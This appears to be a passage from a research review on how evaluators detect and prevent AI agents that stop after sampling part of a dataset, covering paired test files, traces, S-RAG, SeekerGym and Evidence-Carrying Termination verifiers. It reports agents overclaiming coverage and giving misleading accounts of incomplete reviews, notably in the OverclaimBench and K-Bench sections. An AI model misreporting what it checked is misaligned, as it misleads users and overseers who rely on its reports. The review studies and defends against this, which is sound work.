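| Draws 100 random rows | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Runs a correct script over every row | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The pattern of errors therefore helps identify the agent's method, even without a trace. The test also needs files with no unapproved payments, or an agent could pass by always reporting one.

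Zhu and colleagues changed the layout of whole benchmarks but kept the same questions and answers. On a synthetic benchmark, they removed the known shortcuts and compared two methods of improving a harness. Their own method, which had searched for such layout changes during development, reached 38.30% accuracy, while a method that had relied on held-back tasks reached 18.27%. On 21 software tasks, changing the format of the instructions and tool outputs cut the other method's improvement from 8.57 to 3.81 percentage points. This result is weaker than it seems because the difference is equivalent to one task out of 21.

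A trace gives more direct evidence of what an agent covered. For text files, evaluators can check which lines reached the model, as Smyth and colleagues did in OverclaimBench. For tables, the harness would also have to record which rows the agent's code used, because a script can process 10,000 rows and print a single number.

### Cost, understanding and valid shortcuts

Reading traces takes time and money. According to CAISI, manual review can take prohibitively long, and spot checks may miss rare behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a model can review a log in a few passes, whereas the original agent needed a model call at every step. They also consider it easier to recognise a particular behaviour than to carry out the whole task. But their tests show that model reviewers need human checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 of the τ-Bench airline tasks as flawed, and manual review confirmed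 only 24 of them. Coverage can take less time and money to measure, because a program can compare the rows in a file with the rows in a trace, and tests that use paired files don't require a trace.

High coverage doesn't show that an agent understood the data, since some agents in the earlier studies computed over every row and still used the wrong query. If evaluators awarded points for coverage, developers might train agents to print everything. Low coverage is more informative, because if an agent never saw or processed the rows that decide the answer, its answer can't depend on them. Evaluators can use low coverage to identify lucky successes without rewarding agents for reading more.

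The most serious objection to grading the process is that it can penalize agents for good ideas. For example, a grader that required agents to read all the data would mark down an agent that ruled out duplicate payments by relying on a database rule against them. CAISI made a similar mistake in one of its cybersecurity tests. It barred agents from looking up any further details about a vulnerability, although human researchers would often download the software's source code. CAISI later changed the instructions to allow such downloads.

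Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmarks are meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if conditions changed slightly. They are responding to the stronger view, held by some people, that any success counts, however the agent achieved it. An answer based on the first 100 rows might be wrong for next month's file, while one that relies on the database rule would still be right as long as the rule was in force.

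Evaluators can allow for valid shortcuts by asking whether the agent's evidence is enough to answer the question, rather than whether the agent followed a particular procedure. A single unapproved payment would then be enough to support the answer "not every payment was approved". Evaluators must decide in advance what evidence is sufficient for each task, which is simple for a column of statuses but much harder for a written review. Shi and colleagues count this decision among the basic difficulties for judges that use tools. Paired files avoid the problem when the answer is clear-cut, because an agent can pass by any method that distinguishes the two files.

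## Making agents show that they covered the data

Paired files and traces can expose an agent that stopped after 100 rows, but someone with a real payments file wants the agent to check the rest before it answers. Remedies differ in how much they leave to the model's judgment. They range from written guidance, which still lets the model decide when it has done enough, to a program that withholds the answer until the recorded evidence meets a fixed standard.

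### Written guidance

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published instructions for agents that answer questions about tables containing errors. The agent should select rows with code that runs over the full table, and never copy row numbers from a "sorted, filtered, or truncated preview". Before submitting, it should check that its code found the expected records and produced the kind of answer the question asked for. Once it has a valid result, it should submit it immediately instead of deriving it again.

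The researchers tested the guidance on 313 questions with Qwen Plus. Two versions of the agent received the same tables and the same lists of suspected errors, but one had the full guidance and the other had only general rules about when to correct or drop a row. The full guidance raised accuracy from 58.5% to 64.9%, correcting 47 wrong answers but making 27 right answers wrong.

The researchers then removed one group of rules at a time:

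| Guidance | Correct answers out of 313 | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 203 | |
| Without rules for recovering missing or invalid values | 186 | −5.4 (−11.3 to 0.0) |
| Without rules for inconsistent formats | 190 | −4.2 (−7.6 to −0.4) |
| Without the checks on running code and submitting | 197 | −1.9 (−6.7 to 3.0) |

The instructions about previews and submission belong to the last group, so the evidence that they helped is weak. But every agent had the whole table in its prompt, and every version kept a separate turn for checking the suspected errors. The warning about previews might matter more to an agent that had seen only 100 rows, but the experiment didn't include such an agent.

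The step that produced the lists of suspected errors relied less on the model being thorough. The model read each table five times, with the rows in a new random order each time, and a program combined the results. In the 141 tables where the researchers had identified faulty rows that mattered, the five readings together found all of those rows 78.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for five readings in the original order. Shuffling helps because models are more likely to miss a faulty row in some positions than in others.

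Together, the shuffled readings and the guidance raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points across five models, compared with an ordinary agent that could run code. The smallest gain, for GPT-5 Mini, could have been due to chance. The method takes five extra model calls and a turn for repairs. Even when the readings had found every faulty row, Qwen Plus answered 39 of 111 questions wrongly.

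Instructions can also require agents to divide the work among subagents. In OverclaimBench, this made agents open more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete still misled the user.

### Turning documents into a table

A script can count the statuses in a payments file, but it can't do the same for 10,000 letters about payments. The usual way to answer questions about many documents is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds the passages that look most relevant and gives them to a model. This works when one passage contains the answer, but a model asked for a count or an average across all the documents can use only the passages that the search returned.

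*Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about the average number of goals per tournament at the 22 football World Cups up to 2022, which is 123.64. Passage search found figures for only 13 tournaments, and the model correctly divided their total by 13 to get 133.8. Another system put as many articles as it could into the context window, but only eight fit, and it got 119.25.

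The S-RAG system builds a table before anyone asks a question. A model reads 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions and proposes columns, such as a hotel's city and guest rating. A program then passes every document to a model, which fills in one row for each. When a user asks a question, a model translates it into a database query, and the database computes the answer over all the rows. The model doing the translation also receives statistics for each column, including the distinct values in text columns. Seeing those values would keep it from searching for "declined" in a column that uses "rejected".

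The model still has to read each document correctly, but it no longer chooses which documents to read or when to stop. The table below gives the share of answers that a judge model accepted. The 50 finance questions come from a public benchmark and require calculations on company reports.

| System | 350 hotel pages | 22 World Cup articles | Company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-RAG, columns chosen by the researchers | 0.899 | 0.856 | 0.725 |
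| S-RAG, columns chosen by a model | 0.518 | 0.769 | 0.234 |
| Passage search | 0.331 | 0.676 | 0.598 |
| As many documents as fit | 0.473 | 0.441 | 0.040 |
| OpenAI's service with file search | 0.184 | 0.566 | 0.593 |

The hotel questions are the fairest test because the researchers invented the hotels, so a model can't answer from memory. OpenAI's o3 answered 71% of the World Cup questions correctly without any documents. On the hotel pages, passage search returned 40 passages, so the model could see at most 40 of the 350 hotels. OpenAI's service did worse even though it could search repeatedly, which Koshorek and colleagues attribute to the model's inability to determine when to stop searching.

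S-RAG depends heavily on how its columns are defined. For the company reports, the model described one column as the company's capital expenditure but gave no unit. Two companies then both had the value 1, which meant a million for one and a billion for the other. The table included every report, but its capital expenditure figures could not be compared. Choosing the columns by hand took a few hours, which is reasonable for a collection that people will query often but excessive for a single question. The method also assumes that all the documents describe the same kind of thing.

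### Filtering without losing evidence

A table can't answer a question about something it has no column for. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, therefore leave the documents as text and have an agent search them anew for each question. The agent first resolves ambiguities. For example, the answer to "How many experiments mention dataset X?" depends on whether each paper or each section counts as one. The agent then narrows the collection with filters, such as keywords, but keeps a copy of every earlier stage so it can go back if a filter removes too much. Finally, a model reads the remaining passages in batches and merges duplicates.

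The researchers tested this on questions about research papers, such as how many datasets the papers use for a certain purpose. They mixed the relevant papers with unrelated ones, so only about 1% of the 16,294 passages were relevant. With GPT-4o mini, the agent's filters kept 21.1% of the relevant passages, compared with 9.2% for the best competing system. Without the unrelated papers, the filters kept 62.3%. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model they tried on the full collection, kept 49.0%, which is still too few to support an exact count.

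The agent's counts on the full collection were also off by 3.2 on average, while a basic passage search was off by 2.3 despite finding only 0.8% of the relevant passages. An evaluator who compared only the counts would therefore prefer the passage search. A low guess can often be close because 197 of the benchmark's original 362 questions have an answer of five or less, although some answers are as high as 29.

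### Estimating how much is missing

When nobody knows how much relevant material exists, an agent could estimate the share it has found and stop once the estimate is high enough. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps. An agent received the summary of a Wikipedia article or a machine-learning survey and had up to 100 search queries to find the rest of the document's passages. The best agents found 42.5% of the passages from Wikipedia articles and 29.2% of those from surveys.

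Agents found more when the researchers gave them an outline that marked each missing passage. Qwen3-235B, for example, rose from 41.0% to 57.6% on Wikipedia. The outline helped partly by showing where to look, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of making gaps visible. It still suggests that a harness could help by listing unread files or row ranges.

In the second test, Kim and colleagues gave models random selections of a document's passages and asked what share of the document they had received. For each model, they used half of the cases to find the error q that about 90% of its estimates stayed within. The interval for a new estimate ĉ runs from ĉ − q to ĉ + q. This method, called conformal prediction, produces intervals that contain the true share at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new cases resemble the ones used to find q. The same guarantee holds for a model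 that estimates poorly, but its intervals are wider.

The proposed rule is to stop when

ĉ − q ≥ δ

where δ is the share of the material that the user requires. For the best model, GPT-oss-120b, q was 0.38 on Wikipedia. Even if that model reported having found everything, the lower end of its interval would be only 0.62. With δ set at 0.9, the agent would never stop before its budget ran out. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, q was 0.74, so the lower end could never exceed 0.26.

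Four of the six models estimated their completeness less accurately than if they had always given the average share. All six tended to overestimate when they had found almost nothing, which is when answering would be least justified. These were small or older models, and a better estimator would give narrower intervals. But Kim and colleagues did not test the stopping rule on a running agent. An agent's searches tend to find the easy passages first, so the passages it has found are not a random selection.

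A program can count the rows in the payments file, so there is no need to estimate coverage. An agent that has covered 100 of 10,000 rows has covered 1% of the file.

### Evidence-Carrying Termination

Liu, whose definition of "premature unsupported termination" came up earlier, takes the decision to stop away from the model. In Evidence-Carrying Termination, the agent can propose an answer, but a program decides whether the recorded evidence supports it. The procedure has four steps:

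1. Someone other than the agent supplies a task contract. It lists the parts that the answer must have, the records and dates that the evidence must cover, how much evidence each part needs, and which calculations the agent may use.
2. While the agent works, a program keeps a ledger with a receipt for each tool call. The receipt records where a value came from, what it covers and whether the call succeeded. It also contains hashes of the request and the response, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the contents.
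3. To finish, the agent submits a certificate. For each part of the answer, the certificate gives the value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that connects them.
4. A verifier, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, checks that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger and that no required part is missing. It checks that each cited receipt exists, records a successful call and has the right scope. Then it replays the calculation and compares the result with the agent's value.

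The verifier returns "complete" if every check passes. Otherwise, it returns "continue" with a code for the reason, and the agent can look for more evidence.

Liu first tested the verifier on 36 generated tasks with eight faults each, such as a missing part of the answer or a receipt that didn't exist. The agent should not have been allowed to finish in any of these 288 cases. Evidence-Carrying Termination approved none of them, while the main comparison system approved 252. Accepting the agent's own declaration that it was done also led to 252 approvals. A language model that read the full trace approved only 56, but it held back 18 of the 36 correct answers.

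The faults closely match the verifier's checks, and Liu acknowledges that this gives the verifier an advantage. A second experiment with running agents is more informative. Agents that started without enough evidence stopped too soon in 40 of 66 runs under the comparison controller, and in none under the new method. Across all 132 runs, including the 66 that started with enough evidence, the new method reached a supported answer in 97 and the controller in 92. The verifier prevented unsupported answers without reducing the number of supported ones. But 35 of the new method's runs ended without a supported answer, under a limit of four decisions and three further tool calls.

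Compared with the controller, each run took on average 0.9 more turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. The number of tool calls barely changed. That is little overhead for one important question, but the tasks were also small, and the figures may not apply to a review of hundreds of files.

### A certificate for "every payment was approved"

Suppose an agent has printed the first 100 payments and wants to certify that every payment was approved. One of the calculations that Liu's verifier allows is a set union, which here collects the different statuses in the evidence. The certificate could contain:

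- **Part of the answer:** the statuses that occur in the payments file
- **Value:** "approved" and no other
- **Evidence:** receipt 1, from the call that printed rows 1 to 100
- **Calculation:** the union of the statuses in the receipt

Whether this certificate passes depends on the contract:

| Check | The contract names only the file | The contract also requires rows 1 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
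| The certificate matches the task and ledger | Pass | Pass |
| The required part of the answer is present | Pass | Pass |
| The receipt records a successful call on the right file | Pass | Pass |
| The receipt covers the required rows | No such requirement | Fail, with 100 of 10,000 rows |
| The replay gives the same value | Pass | Not reached |
| Decision | Complete | Continue |

With the first contract, the verifier approves a false answer. It correctly confirms that every status in the receipt is "approved", but nothing in the contract indicates that 9,900 rows are missing. Liu guarantees only that an approved claim follows from the recorded evidence, provided that the contract states what the task requires and the receipts are accurate.

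With the second contract, the agent has to continue. If it collects the status of every row, the union will include a status other than "approved", so the same certificate will fail the replay. The agent can then certify the true answer, that ten payments were not approved.

A script that processes 10,000 rows may print only a few totals, so the harness has to record in the receipt which rows the script used. If the receipt listed a 100-row preview as "the payments file", the preview could pass as complete evidence. A script could also cover every row but search for the wrong status. The replay only repeats the arithmetic on the script's output, so it would not reveal this mistake unless the contract also specified the query.

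A ledger doesn't help if nobody checks its contents. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) compares ways of deciding whether the records of an agent's work are sufficient for oversight. A check that only looked for the presence of a ledger wrongly approved 32 of 64 cases, and one that only looked for the presence of any trace wrongly approved 48. Validators that inspected the contents approved only the eight complete cases. This benchmark also used constructed cases with known defects.

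### When the contract asks for too little or too much

Liu's tasks came from six templates, such as looking up a value or finding the largest few, so their contracts could be precise. Ordinary users don't write contracts, but a harness could supply some automatically, for instance by requiring all the rows whenever an answer contains "every", "none" or an exact count. A model could also draft the contract, but a model that would stop after 100 rows might write a contract that requires only 100.

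A contract for written work, such as a review of 240 proofs, could require a receipt for each file. This would stop an agent from opening one proof and claiming to have read them all. But even a good contract couldn't establish that the agent had understood the proofs, because the replay handles only a fixed list of calculations.

Requiring the agent to read every row for every question would waste effort. The waste is trivial when one script can read the whole column, but not when a model has to read 10,000 complaints one by one. If the question is whether any payment was declined, the verifier shouldn't send the agent back for the remaining rows once it has found a declined payment. A rough average needs only a properly drawn random sample, so the contract should specify the sample's size and how the agent must draw it.

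### Stating what the answer rests on

The easiest measure is for the agent to state what it checked: "I read rows 1 to 100 of 10,000, and all of them were approved." This doesn't require a contract. The user can see what is missing and ask for the rest, although the evidence itself is no better. In the World Cup example, both wrong answers stated how many tournaments they had averaged. A reader who knew that there had been 22 could have rejected an average based on 13 or 8.

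An agent's own statement of what it covered is often unreliable. Most incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading even though the prompts asked for this statement. Smyth and colleagues did not run the same tasks without that request, so asking may have helped somewhat, but it wasn't enough.

False reports are common outside file reviews too. *K-Bench* (2026) evaluates agents on real scientific requests, with three judges for each run. Overclaiming was the most frequent fault. Judges reported it in 31.4% of their assessments, compared with 12.5% for premature completion. They often disagreed, though. At least one judge found overclaiming in 54.4% of runs, but all three found it in only 12.9%.

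The harness could write the statement instead, since it has the record of what the agent did. OverclaimBench already uses such a record to measure coverage of files. A harness that also tracked rows could add a line under the answer "every payment was approved" to report that the agent had 100 of 10,000 rows in context and had processed none. That would remove the agent's opportunity to misreport its coverage. None of these experiments tested whether users would act on such a line, or whether agents would read more if they knew it would appear.
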